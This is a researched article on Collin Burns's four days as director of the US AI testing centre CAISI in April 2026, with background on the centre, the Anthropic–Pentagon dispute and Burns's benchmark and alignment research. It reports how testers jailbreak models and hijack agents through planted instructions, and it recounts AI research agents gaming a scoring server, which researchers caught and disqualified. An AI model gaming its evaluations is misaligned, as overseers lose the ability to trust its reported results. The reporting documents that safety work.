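# Collin Burns's four days as director of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, April 2026

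## The federal AI testing centre and the government's dispute with Anthropic, 2023 to April 2026

In April 2026 the US Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, an AI researcher, to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests advanced AI models. He had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, which both build such models. He was removed within four days. People who spoke to the Washington Post attributed his removal to his time at Anthropic, which was then fighting the administration in court. The department said only that it had gone in a different direction.

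### Origin and work of the centre

The Biden administration announced the office in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. Britain set up a counterpart the same month, around the time of the AI Safety Summit it hosted. Biden had recently signed an executive order on AI that gave the Commerce Department new responsibilities, and the department put the institute inside one of its agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST works on measurement science and technical standards, and NIST's *Our Leadership Team* describes it as non-regulatory.

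It is slightly unclear what created the institute. MeriTalk, a trade outlet that covers government technology, credited the executive order. The Commerce Department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* says more loosely that the institute exists "at the direction of President Biden", partly to support the work that the order assigned. Donald Trump rescinded the order almost immediately after returning to office in early 2025, but the institute survived (Fortune, 2025), so it evidently did not depend on the order alone. Its position was still weak, and in the spring of 2026 MeriTalk reported calls in Congress to make the centre permanent by law.

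Most of the centre's testing relies on voluntary agreements with developers. The institute reached its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which let it test their models before release, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025). This was well before Anthropic's dispute with the administration. By March 2026 the centre had agreements with three frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, according to slides NIST (2026) prepared for its outside advisory committee. The slides didn't name the labs.

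According to the same slides, a lab that signs gives the centre's staff privileged access to a model both before and after release. The lab also waives its terms of service so that the testers may "jailbreak" the model (prompt it to bypass its safety limits) and probe it for security holes. The centre shares the results with the lab in confidence, and the lab can use them to improve its safeguards.

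In June 2025 the Commerce Department instructed the centre's testers to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as those to cybersecurity and biosecurity and those from chemical weapons. In practice, they assess how much a model could help someone break into a computer network or make a weapon. The centre also runs automated tests of general ability in software engineering, reasoning and mathematics, and it assesses Chinese models, including DeepSeek's, soon after their release.

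Some of the work is closer to laboratory research. To study AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, the centre built a replica of Google's suite of office programs and had language models fill it with thousands of realistic files. It then measured how easily an attacker could hijack an agent working in the replica, for example by planting instructions in material the agent would read. A second system uses an evolutionary search to find attacks, keeping and varying the ones that work, and records how much effort it takes to break each model. NIST reported that Chinese models were considerably more vulnerable than the American ones.

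The centre chairs a task force of federal agencies on national security testing. In March 2026 its members included the Pentagon, the National Security Agency, the Energy Department, Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. The centre's director would therefore work closely with the Pentagon, which by then was in open conflict with Anthropic.

The centre's remaining work is on guidelines and standards. It took public comments on a draft guide to automated AI evaluations until 31 March 2026, and received about 400 submissions on how to secure AI agents. It also helps industry write standards, which are voluntary too.

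The functions that the department assigned to the centre do not include the power to make a developer hand over a model or to block a release, so a company that disliked the centre's findings could publish its model anyway. The centre has technical staff, access that companies have agreed to give, and connections to the security agencies. Its usefulness depends a good deal on whether the labs and the rest of the government trust it.

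### The renaming of 2025

In February 2025 the administration left the institute's staff out of a Paris summit on AI. Later that month *Fortune* relayed reports that NIST was about to lose as many as 500 of its roughly 3,400 employees. The magazine wrongly judged the institute "effectively done for".

By late May the administration was planning to rename the office instead. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported the name then under consideration and cited a draft press release under which the office would keep largely the same responsibilities. On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a name without the word "safety", the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

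Lutnick presented this as a break with the past. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he said that national security had served for too long as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and he promised that innovators would no longer be limited by these standards. It is hard to see which standards he meant, since the institute's agreements were voluntary and its parent agency does not regulate. But the list of functions beneath his statement kept the voluntary agreements and the testing for dangerous capabilities.

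New tasks on the list included assessing the AI systems of "adversaries" for back doors and other covert behaviour, and representing the United States abroad against what the department called burdensome foreign regulation. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* compared these with the priorities that the institute's first director had described in March 2024, which were reducing the risks of models and watermarking content so that people could tell synthetic material from real. The new brief focused more on competition with China and less on AI's effects on the public.

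Officials disagreed about how much testing the centre should do. In July 2025 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wanted NIST "to go back to basics" on AI standards and not to focus on safety evaluation, according to FedScoop's *Kratsios*. He spoke one day after the White House published its AI Action Plan, which called for NIST to build and maintain evaluations of AI's national security risks. The plan seems to have prevailed, because evaluations take up most of what the March 2026 slides report about CAISI. The office has been renamed again and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but evaluations remain among its functions. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the 2025 list of functions almost word for word.

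### The director's post, and who held it

The director provides "executive leadership, management, and oversight" of the office, in the words of NIST's *Elizabeth Kelly* (2024), and coordinates its work with other AI efforts across the government. The Commerce Department appoints the director without a Senate vote, so an administration can fill the CAISI post quickly. Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, named the first director, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*. The director of NIST, one level up, needs Senate confirmation.

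NIST (2024) announced on 7 February 2024 that Raimondo had chosen Elizabeth Kelly as director. Kelly was a lawyer who had worked on financial regulation and technology policy at the White House. People with research backgrounds took charge of the technical side, including Paul Christiano, whom Raimondo made head of AI safety to design and run the tests of frontier models. Christiano had earlier led the language model alignment team at OpenAI, so there was a precedent for hiring from a leading lab, although not as director.

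Kelly left on 5 February 2025, and it is unclear who ran the office for the next fourteen months. Neither NIST nor the Commerce Department appears to have announced a successor or an acting director. Five days after her departure, Axios (2025) reported that NIST itself was waiting for a permanent head and that Craig Burkhardt, a deputy whom the administration had installed in January, was filling in. In a June 2025 presentation, Burkhardt (2025), in *NIST Announcements*, listed the acting heads of several NIST offices and described the new CAISI, but did not name anyone running it. In March 2026 Andrew Kane, CAISI's chief of staff, introduced it to the advisory committee.

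Kane or someone like him most likely handled the daily work while NIST's leadership supervised. A Commerce spokesperson confirmed in Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026) that the NIST director oversees the centre. But NIST had no permanent director until Arvind Raman took the oath on 30 June 2026. When the department chose Burns that April, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, the top posts at both the centre and NIST had long been vacant.

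In July 2026, Сизов (2026), writing in Ukrainian in *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку*, and 张, writing in Chinese in *特朗普新任命的“AI沙皇”辞职，白宫AI战略再生变数*, reported that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised Trump on technology, led the centre before Burns. This is almost certainly a mistake. Both articles give his title as White House AI and crypto czar, a post on the president's staff rather than in the Commerce Department, and neither gives the date of his appointment to CAISI or names who made it. They also make the same points in much the same order, so they probably share a source and should not count as two confirmations. Stanciuc (2026), writing the same week in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, kept Sacks's White House job separate from the leadership of CAISI. Sacks influenced AI policy until he stepped down in March 2026, which may be how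 the confusion arose.

### The break between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot Claude, had a contract with the Pentagon, and by early 2026 the military was using Claude in classified settings. The company wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (Boak and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said Anthropic must allow any use the Pentagon deemed lawful.

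After months of private talks, the dispute became public in the last week of February 2026. Hegseth issued an ultimatum with a deadline of Friday 27 February. Military officials warned that they might declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk", the Pentagon's formal label for a supplier it considers a danger to national security. On Thursday 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company "cannot in good conscience accede" to the demands. *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) also reported Anthropic's complaint that the Pentagon's latest contract language looked like a compromise but included legal wording that would let officials disregard the safeguards "at will".

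On the Friday, Trump wrote on Truth Social that most federal agencies must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology. He called the company's people "Leftwing nut jobs" and accused them of trying to strong-arm the Pentagon. Shortly after the deadline, Hegseth announced on social media that he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk.

The designation threatened Anthropic more than the loss of the contract did. O'Brien and Toropin judged that the company could afford to lose the Pentagon's money, but the designation could stop other military suppliers, including many large companies, from working with it. The government normally reserves the designation for firms tied to foreign adversaries and had never before applied it to an American company.

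Most agencies had to stop using Anthropic's technology at once. Even though the Pentagon was the only department that had declared Anthropic a danger, it got six months because Claude was already embedded in military platforms. In the same announcement, Trump said the company could face "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during the phase-out.

Hegseth's underlying argument was about who should decide what the military does. He testified to Congress on 30 April that Anthropic was "run by an ideological lunatic" who should not have the sole say. The argument is serious despite the insult, because Congress and the courts decide what the armed forces may do, and an unelected contractor that can refuse particular lawful operations has a kind of veto over them.

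Anthropic replied that it had asked for only two narrow limits in a contract that otherwise left the military free. The "any lawful use" standard is also weaker than it sounds, because the Pentagon's own lawyers would initially decide what counts as lawful. If Anthropic described the legal wording of the final offer correctly, the dispute was more about whether a written limit would bind the Pentagon at all than about surveillance or weapons themselves. The Pentagon's draft is not public, so outsiders cannot confirm Anthropic's description.

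Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, called Anthropic's limits reasonable and said that the language models behind chatbots were not ready for fully autonomous weapons. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI and is one of Amodei's fiercest rivals, said he mostly trusted Anthropic and suggested that most of the field shared its red lines. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked whether politics rather than careful analysis was driving the decision. Elon Musk sided with the administration and wrote that Anthropic "hates Western Civilization". Musk had an interest in the outcome because the Pentagon was planning to bring his company's chatbot, Grok, onto its classified networks.

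Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement law at George Washington University, criticised regulation by contract in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*. She said the agency that negotiates the contract ends up setting policy for the entire administration, and other agencies that dislike the result then look for exceptions.

Anthropic challenged the supply chain designation in two federal courts. In March Rita Lin, a US district judge, blocked enforcement of Trump's directive that all agencies stop using the company's products. The government-wide ban was therefore not in force when Burns was appointed, but the Pentagon remained hostile to Anthropic, and their litigation continued through April. Both measures dealt with Anthropic's products and its business partners. No published account indicates that either covered the hiring of former Anthropic employees.

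### Mythos Preview and the thaw of April 2026

On 7 April Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model that made it harder for the US government to avoid dealing with the company. Anthropic said the model was better than human experts at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. It called the model "strikingly capable" and for that reason did not release it generally, but gave access to about 40 organizations. Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorgan Chase were among the members of Project Glasswing, an initiative to find and repair flaws in critical software before attackers could use them.

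Some industry experts wondered whether Anthropic's description of its own model as too dangerous to sell was marketing. Two reactions count against that view. The UK's AI Security Institute, CAISI's counterpart, ran its own evaluation and found the model a "step up" from earlier ones, able to exploit poorly defended systems. Sacks, a longtime critic of Anthropic who had by then left the White House, said on his podcast that people should take the warning seriously. He admitted that he always asks whether Anthropic is using fear as a tactic, but he gave it credit on cybersecurity. He reasoned that a model that gets better at writing code also gets better at finding bugs and combining several of them into a working attack.

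Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and policy chief, played down the idea that Mythos was unique. He expected other companies to have similar systems within months, and Chinese developers to release such models openly 12 to 18 months after that. If he was right, the government needed to understand what these systems could do, whatever it thought of Anthropic. Studying such abilities was already part of CAISI's job.

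Axios reported on 1 May that federal agencies had begun testing Mythos alongside other companies' most advanced cyber models, despite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The White House had once considered an executive order to remove Anthropic from government systems entirely, but by the end of April it was weighing an executive action that might provide a way to end the dispute.

Friction remained, though. The Wall Street Journal reported that the government opposed Anthropic's plan to give more companies access to Mythos, arguing that Anthropic lacked the computing power. Anthropic denied having a shortage and described its talks with officials as collaborative.

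The clearest sign of a change was a meeting planned for Friday 17 April between Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. Wiles wanted to sound him out about the company's newest model, less than two months after Trump had written that his administration "will not do business with them again!" In June, ARY News' *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position* dated an apparent easing of tensions from Amodei's visit to the White House.

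The official who described the plan to Boak and O'Brien, on condition of anonymity, avoided calling it a reconciliation. The official said that the administration was talking to advanced AI labs in general about their models and the security of software, and that any new technology the government might use would first have to undergo a period of technical evaluation. Anthropic declined to comment before the meeting.

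## Collin Burns's research career before the appointment

Before the Commerce Department picked him to run CAISI, Collin Burns had worked on machine learning for about seven years, first at two universities and then at two of the labs whose models the centre tests. Most of his best-known work is about measuring what a model can do, or getting reliable answers from a model when nobody can check them.

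### Education and posts

Burns has a bachelor's degree in computer science from Columbia University. In 2021 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on the risks of advanced AI, gave him a fellowship as he was about to begin a doctorate in computer science at the University of California, Berkeley. According to the foundation's profile, he was especially keen on using language to control and interpret machine learning models.

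At Berkeley he worked with the computer scientists Dan Klein and Jacob Steinhardt. By December 2023 he was at OpenAI, on a team that studied "superalignment", the company's word for the problem of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. It is unclear whether he finished his doctorate. His page in an online computer science bibliography lists thirteen papers between 2019 and 2026 and no thesis, but such lists are often incomplete.

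MeriTalk reported that his LinkedIn profile listed him as a member of technical staff at Anthropic from December 2024. Labs give that title to both junior and senior researchers and engineers, so his rank is unclear. If he stayed until the government hired him, he was there for about sixteen months, including the weeks of Anthropic's public break with the Pentagon. Two papers in the bibliography date from this period, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (June 2025) and *Chunky Post-Training* (February 2026). Judging by their titles, he was still working on the questions he had taken up at Berkeley and OpenAI, not on anything related to military contracts.

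Burns also says on his website that in 2015 he broke the world record for a single Rubik's Cube solve, with a time of 5.25 seconds.

### Tests of knowledge and mathematics

Burns first became known for his work on benchmarks, fixed sets of questions that researchers use to compare models. He was second author on two that became standard in the field. Dan Hendrycks, then at Berkeley, was lead author on both.

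*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced a test known as MMLU because existing tests had become too easy. Models had reached superhuman scores within a year on GLUE, a set of language tasks from 2018, and had roughly matched people on its harder successor about a year after that. MMLU has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and medicine. Students collected them by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing exam.

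Each question has four options. An easy one is how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100 (76). A law question is whether a salesman can recover damages, and on what ground, if he ignores a "no trespassing" sign and is hurt by an explosive charge buried in the driveway. The testers showed a model up to five solved examples and then the new question, and counted the letter from A to D with the highest probability as the model's answer.

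Random guessing on the test gives a score of 25%. The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), scored 43.9%, while the three smaller versions did about as well as guessing. Online crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%, and experts would score an estimated 89.8% or so. GPT-3's scores varied widely by subject, with 69% on US foreign policy and 26% on college chemistry. It could recite the order of arithmetic operations but completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3.

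The second benchmark, MATH, appeared the following spring in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021). It contains 12,500 problems from American high school competitions. The model has to produce a final answer, such as a fraction, rather than choose from options, and a program checks whether it matches the correct one. In one of the simpler problems, Tom has a red, a green and a blue marble and three identical yellow ones, and the model has to find how many different groups of two he can choose. He can take two yellows (one group) or two different colours out of four (six groups), so the answer is 7.

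The first models scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. For comparison, the researchers gave 20 of the problems to a few university students, who had an hour and no calculator. One who disliked mathematics got 8 right, while a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18 and missed the other two through arithmetic errors.

Accuracy on MATH rose so slowly with model size that, if the trend had continued, a model would have needed about 10^35 parameters to reach 40%, more than 10^23 times as many as GPT-3. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that bigger models alone would not solve MATH and that the field would need new algorithms. They also found that models did worse when they wrote out their working before answering, but much of the improvement in later models came from doing this, once developers had learned to train them for it. The extrapolation was therefore a poor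 guide to how soon machines would do mathematics, although Hendrycks and colleagues were arguably right that something other than size had to change.

Leading models now answer nearly all of the questions in both tests correctly, so the scores no longer distinguish one good model from another, and testers have moved on to harder material. *MathNet* (2026), for instance, collects 30,676 Olympiad-level problems from 47 countries. When the dataset came out in April 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro already solved 78.4% of them. CAISI has the same problem with its own automated tests, because evaluators get no warning about the next model from a test that every frontier model passes.

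### Searching for latent knowledge

Benchmarks like these need an answer key, and Burns's main project at Berkeley was about what to do without one. A model trained to imitate human writing may repeat human mistakes, and a model trained to get high ratings from people may produce errors that the raters can't spot. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed looking inside the model for a signal of what is true, rather than relying on what it writes. They called the signal latent knowledge and the method Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS).

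The method starts from a yes-no question such as "Are cats mammals?" The researchers turn it into two statements, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". Exactly one of them is true, but the method uses no labels showing which. They feed each statement to the model and record the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.

The two lists differ for a trivial reason, because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove this difference, the researchers average the activations of all the "Yes" statements and subtract that average from each statement's activations, then do the same for the "No" statements. The remaining differences should reflect, among other things, which statement is true.

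Next comes a probe, a very small model that reads the activations. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into a probability between 0 and 1 that the statement is true. Call the two probabilities p(yes) and p(no). Training adjusts the weights to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average over all the questions:

loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

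The first term penalizes inconsistency. If "yes" has a probability of 0.9, "no" should have 0.1, and any departure from that adds to the loss. A probe could minimize this term uselessly by answering 0.5 to everything, so the second term, for confidence, pushes one of the two probabilities towards zero. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0 + 0.01, one that gives 0.5 and 0.5 has 0 + 0.25, and one that calls both statements likely, at 0.9 and 0.8, has 0.49 + 0.64.

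To answer a new question, the method averages p(yes) and 1 − p(no) and checks whether the result is above one half. The loss doesn't determine whether a high score means "true" or "false", so in the experiments the researchers tried both readings on each test set and used the correct answers only to choose the more accurate one.

They tried CCS on six models and ten sets of questions, covering film reviews, news topics, common sense and reading comprehension. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, excluding one model that had trained on nine of the ten sets. The usual approach, asking the model and correcting for any bias towards one answer, averaged 67.2%, and its accuracy depended about twice as much on the prompt's wording. A probe trained with the correct answers reached 83.7%, so CCS left a lot of the available information unused.

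The four-point gain was modest, but the results from prompts meant to mislead were more interesting. The researchers put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one, expecting the model to keep answering wrongly. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. CCS seemed to keep working when the model's output got worse. However, Burns and colleagues reported in a footnote that correctly answered questions had much the same effect, so the prefix may have confused the model simply by being unfamiliar. They also said that they had not tested the method on models that actively lie, which is the case that matters most for safety.

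A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, argued in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that the probe need not find truth at all. CCS relies on the idea that truth obeys consistency rules that few other features of a text obey. The team proved that the loss doesn't distinguish truth from any other yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains the letter k. If the probe outputs p(yes) = 1 and p(no) = 0 when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't, both terms of the loss are exactly zero, as they are for a perfect detector of truth.

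The team acknowledged that the proof shows only that such probes exist, not that training would find them, but their experiments showed that it can. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each film-review prompt and trained probes on the activations of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on whether the review was positive dropped to 50%, the same as chance. Many of the CCS probes instead detected perfectly which word had been added.

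Real texts rarely end in "Banana", so the researchers next tried a less artificial prompt. It introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews whom everyone agrees with, and stated her opinion of each review, which the researchers had assigned at random. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion rather than the review's tone. In a third experiment, the prompt described Alice's general attitude without giving her opinion of each text. On the affected examples, almost half of the CCS probes still predicted her opinion.

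A model trained to follow instructions showed a similarly clear effect only when Alice repeated herself emphatically. Even so, the result undercuts the method's most attractive use, checking whether a model's output contradicts its internal information, because the probe may be tracking the opinion of a character in the text instead. Farquhar and colleagues also found that a standard statistical technique, which looks for the direction in which the activations vary most and ignores consistency, gave similar predictions to CCS. There was a hint of this in Burns's own paper, where the same technique scored 70.1% against 71.2% for CCS. The accuracy of CCS seems to come mostly from pairing opposite statements rather than from the loss function.

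### Weak-to-strong generalization

At OpenAI, Burns studied how to train models when people lack the correct answers. Developers steer chatbots mainly by having people rate replies and reinforcing the ones rated highly. This method fails if a model produces, say, a million lines of code too complicated for any rater to follow. Researchers can't yet study this situation directly, because they would need a model far more capable than its human raters. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) instead used a small model in place of the human and a large one in place of the future system.

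The experiment has three steps. The researchers first train a small model on a task with correct answers and let it label new examples, which it does with many mistakes. They then train a large model on these flawed labels. Finally they train another copy of the large model on correct labels, to see how well it can do at best. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (weak-to-strong accuracy − weak accuracy) / (best strong accuracy − weak accuracy)

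Suppose the small model is right 60% of the time and the large one reaches 80% when trained on correct labels. If the large model reaches 75% after training on the small model's labels, the PGR is (75 − 60) / (80 − 60), or 0.75. If it copied the small model's answers, including the mistakes, its PGR would be 0.

The large models nearly always did better than their teachers. Burns and his co-authors argued that a large model has already learned the relevant abilities from its initial training on huge amounts of text, so the weak labels only have to indicate which task to perform. CCS rested on the same premise, that the information is in the model and the difficulty is getting it out.

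The share of the performance gap recovered (PGR) varied widely between tasks. On 22 sets of language questions, the largest models often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, the PGR was close to zero with the smallest teachers but could exceed 40% when teacher and student were closer in size. The worst results came from predicting which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer, where the PGR was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%. Because this task is the closest to how developers align chatbots, Burns and his co-authors took the result as a sign that current methods would probably scale badly to superhuman models.

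Simple changes helped, but each worked only on some tasks. For language questions, the team added a term to the loss that reinforces the student's own confident predictions when they disagree with the teacher's labels. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the typical PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. For chess, training in stages worked better, with each model teaching a slightly larger one. This did little for the language questions and nothing for the preference task.

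When the gap in size between teacher and student was large, longer training could also do harm, as the student first improved and then began to pick up the teacher's errors. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) later gave this a theoretical basis, with bounds on the student's error that depend on the teacher's quality and on not training too much on its labels.

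Burns and colleagues acknowledged two ways the analogy fails. Their large models had learned from text written by people, so they had already seen human-level performance on these tasks. A future system with abilities beyond any human would have no examples at its own level to learn from. It might also be much better at predicting what a human rater would say, and so could more easily reproduce the rater's mistakes. Both differences suggest that the problem will be harder than it looks in the experiment.

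### Anthropic's study of April 2026

On 14 April 2026, six days before Burns started at CAISI, his former employer, Anthropic, published *Automated Alignment Researchers*, which describes an experiment in which AI agents researched the same problem. Two human researchers first spent seven days refining four of the best existing methods on two small, freely available Qwen models, and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then took over. They each had a place to run code, a forum for sharing findings with the others, and a server that returned a PGR score for every idea they submitted. They reached 0.97 after five days and 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000.

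The number is less impressive than it looks, mostly for reasons Anthropic itself gave. The agents had developed their methods on chat tasks. On new tasks, their best method scored 0.94 for mathematics but 0.47 for code, and their second-best made results on code worse. The best method brought no statistically significant improvement when applied to Claude Sonnet 4, a full-scale commercial model. The design also poses a difficulty, because the server needed the correct answers to calculate its scores, and weak-to-strong research is meant to prepare for cases in which nobody has them.

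Some agents also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it skipped the weak teacher and had the strong model choose that answer every time. Another ran the code it was supposed to judge and read off the result. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries.

In a later study, Anthropic had Claude try to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and flattery. In one part, which resembled the situation Burns's team had tried to imitate, Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to correct an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the distance to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8, which had gone through the company's normal training. A monitoring model that read about 1,600 transcripts from the wider study found attempts to cheat in 39 of them.

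### How the record fits the director's job

The benchmark work is directly relevant to CAISI's automated tests. Burns co-authored APPS, a test of programming ability, as well as MMLU and MATH. His research on getting hidden abilities and information out of models is also relevant, though less obviously. A lab that submits a model before release wants to know what a determined user could get it to do, and testers who fail to bring out an ability will report that the model lacks it.

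None of the thirteen papers in the bibliography appears to be about cybersecurity, biosecurity or chemical weapons, which have been the centre's priorities since 2025. They also do not deal with two other parts of the job, technical standards and assessing foreign models for back doors.

There is also no public sign that he had managed an organisation or worked in government. He was the first of twelve authors on the weak-to-strong paper, but ten of them were listed as primary authors, and leading a research project is different from running a federal office. His website mentions no management or government experience, but this is weak evidence because it doesn't list any jobs.

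On paper, Burns was better prepared for Paul Christiano's job in the institute's first year than for Elizabeth Kelly's. Kelly had supplied the government experience and Christiano the research background. Even Christiano had more experience building institutions than Burns is known to have had. According to NIST, Christiano had founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and started a project to test frontier models independently, which became part of the evaluation group METR.

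## The appointment and the four days, 20 to 24 April 2026

Burns started work at CAISI on Monday 20 April and was out on Thursday 23 April. Most of what is known about those days comes from two news reports, one published on Thursday by the Daily Signal, a conservative news site, and the other on Friday by the Washington Post. They agree that the government chose Burns and then replaced him with Chris Fall, a scientist who had served in the first Trump administration, but differ on how far Burns had got into the job and who decided to replace him.

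### How the government chose him

No published account names the official who picked Burns. Mitchell, the Daily Signal's White House correspondent, attributed the choice to the Commerce Department but did not specify whether Secretary Lutnick, NIST or someone else made it. In July, The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) attributed it more broadly to the Trump administration. Lutnick is the obvious candidate because his predecessor personally chose Elizabeth Kelly, but this is a guess. It is also unclear when the department approached Burns, whether it considered anyone else, and whether he had applied.

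Burns probably had a firm offer for some time before he started. Dean Ball, who used to advise the Trump administration on AI, said on social media that Burns had moved across the country for the job and parted with valuable stock in Anthropic. People rarely do either after only an informal conversation. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) relayed Ball's comments along with extracts from the Post's report. It is unclear how Ball knew about the stock or how much it was worth.

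If Ball was right, the stock is also evidence of what the department knew. Federal law generally bars officials from working on matters that affect their own financial interests, so the director of an office that tests Anthropic's models could hardly have kept shares in the company. If Burns gave them up for this reason, someone handling his appointment had probably discussed his ties to Anthropic with him.

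There does not appear to have been a formal announcement of Burns's appointment. When the Biden administration added leaders to the AI Safety Institute in 2024, the Commerce Department issued a press release quoting the director of NIST and Bruce Reed, the White House deputy chief of staff, so the White House publicly backed those hires from the start. By contrast, Mitchell could still report Burns's selection as an exclusive on the day the department reversed it.

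Outsiders had almost no time to react to the appointment before it was reversed. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter, both published posts welcoming it at almost the same time as news of the reversal came out.

### What vetting took place

There is little evidence about vetting. One of the Post's anonymous sources said that some senior White House figures had not been briefed on the selection in advance. Others may have been, and the source was describing who knew about the choice, not whether anyone had checked Burns's background.

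Other outlets put it more strongly. Nimitz Tech's *Weekly 04-27-2026* (2026), a policy newsletter, mentioned "a lack of internal vetting" but named no source and was probably paraphrasing the Post. MeriTalk, which cited the Post, wrote that Burns was removed after the White House "realized" he had worked for Anthropic. Neither is independent evidence that the department failed to vet him.

The department probably knew about Burns's connection to Anthropic, since he listed the company on his LinkedIn profile, where even a cursory check would have found it. The people who chose him likely either didn't regard it as an obstacle or didn't consult those who would. By mid-April they had some reason for optimism, since the White House was arranging its own meeting with Anthropic's chief executive.

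No report specifies whether Burns's post was political or career. The White House personnel office normally clears political appointees, while departments fill most career posts themselves. It is therefore unclear whether Commerce needed White House approval or would merely have been wise to seek it.

### From Monday to Friday

The Monday start date comes from the Post's report, as Slashdot relayed it. When Burns took over CAISI, its work included assessing Mythos, his former employer's most sensitive product. No account addresses whether he would have stepped aside from that work.

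The government's position on Mythos was already inconsistent. Mitchell noted, citing Axios, that the National Security Agency was using Mythos Preview. The agency is part of the Pentagon, which had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk.

The published accounts do not mention any decision Burns made, meeting he held or message he sent to the staff between Monday and Thursday. They also do not give the date when anyone at the White House first objected to him, which could have been before he arrived.

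The White House pushed him out on Thursday, according to people who spoke to the Post on condition of anonymity. One of them, the only source for this detail, said the request for his resignation came that afternoon. The official who made the request has not been identified.

The same day, a Commerce spokesman gave Mitchell a statement that named Fall as the next director and praised his scientific leadership. Unless Fall had already been a candidate, officials had probably approached him before they asked Burns to leave. They therefore likely decided to replace Burns at least some hours, and perhaps days, before asking him to go.

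A Commerce official also thanked Burns for his "willingness to serve" and told Mitchell that the department had decided to move in a different direction. Departments usually thank departing officials for their service, so the wording is slightly odd for someone who had been at work since Monday. It may have been a stock courtesy, but it fits a version of events in which Burns never quite became director.

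The Post published its report on Friday 24 April, claiming that the White House had intervened. About a week later, NIST confirmed Fall's role to MeriTalk, and a Commerce spokesperson repeated the sentence praising him that Mitchell had quoted. MeriTalk took its account of Burns's departure from the Post, not from the department.

### The correction to the Daily Signal's report

Mitchell's article changed after publication. A note at the end reads, "The story previously said that Burns would leave CAISI." A copy stored on 24 April already has this note and matches the text of the later version, so the correction dates from the first day or so. Neither copy has the original wording.

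According to the corrected version, the department selected Fall while Burns was still in onboarding, the paperwork and clearance steps for new government employees. Mitchell also wrote that hiring Burns "would have been significant", suggesting that it had not happened. The headline goes further. It refers to the administration changing its "plan to tap" Burns, which suggests he had not even been tapped, but according to the article's first sentence, the department tapped a new director and only later decided against it.

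The note does not give a reason for the correction or identify who, if anyone, asked for it. The most likely reason is that someone told the Daily Signal that Burns couldn't leave an office he had not fully joined. The outlet repeated the onboarding version in July, when it reported Fall's resignation.

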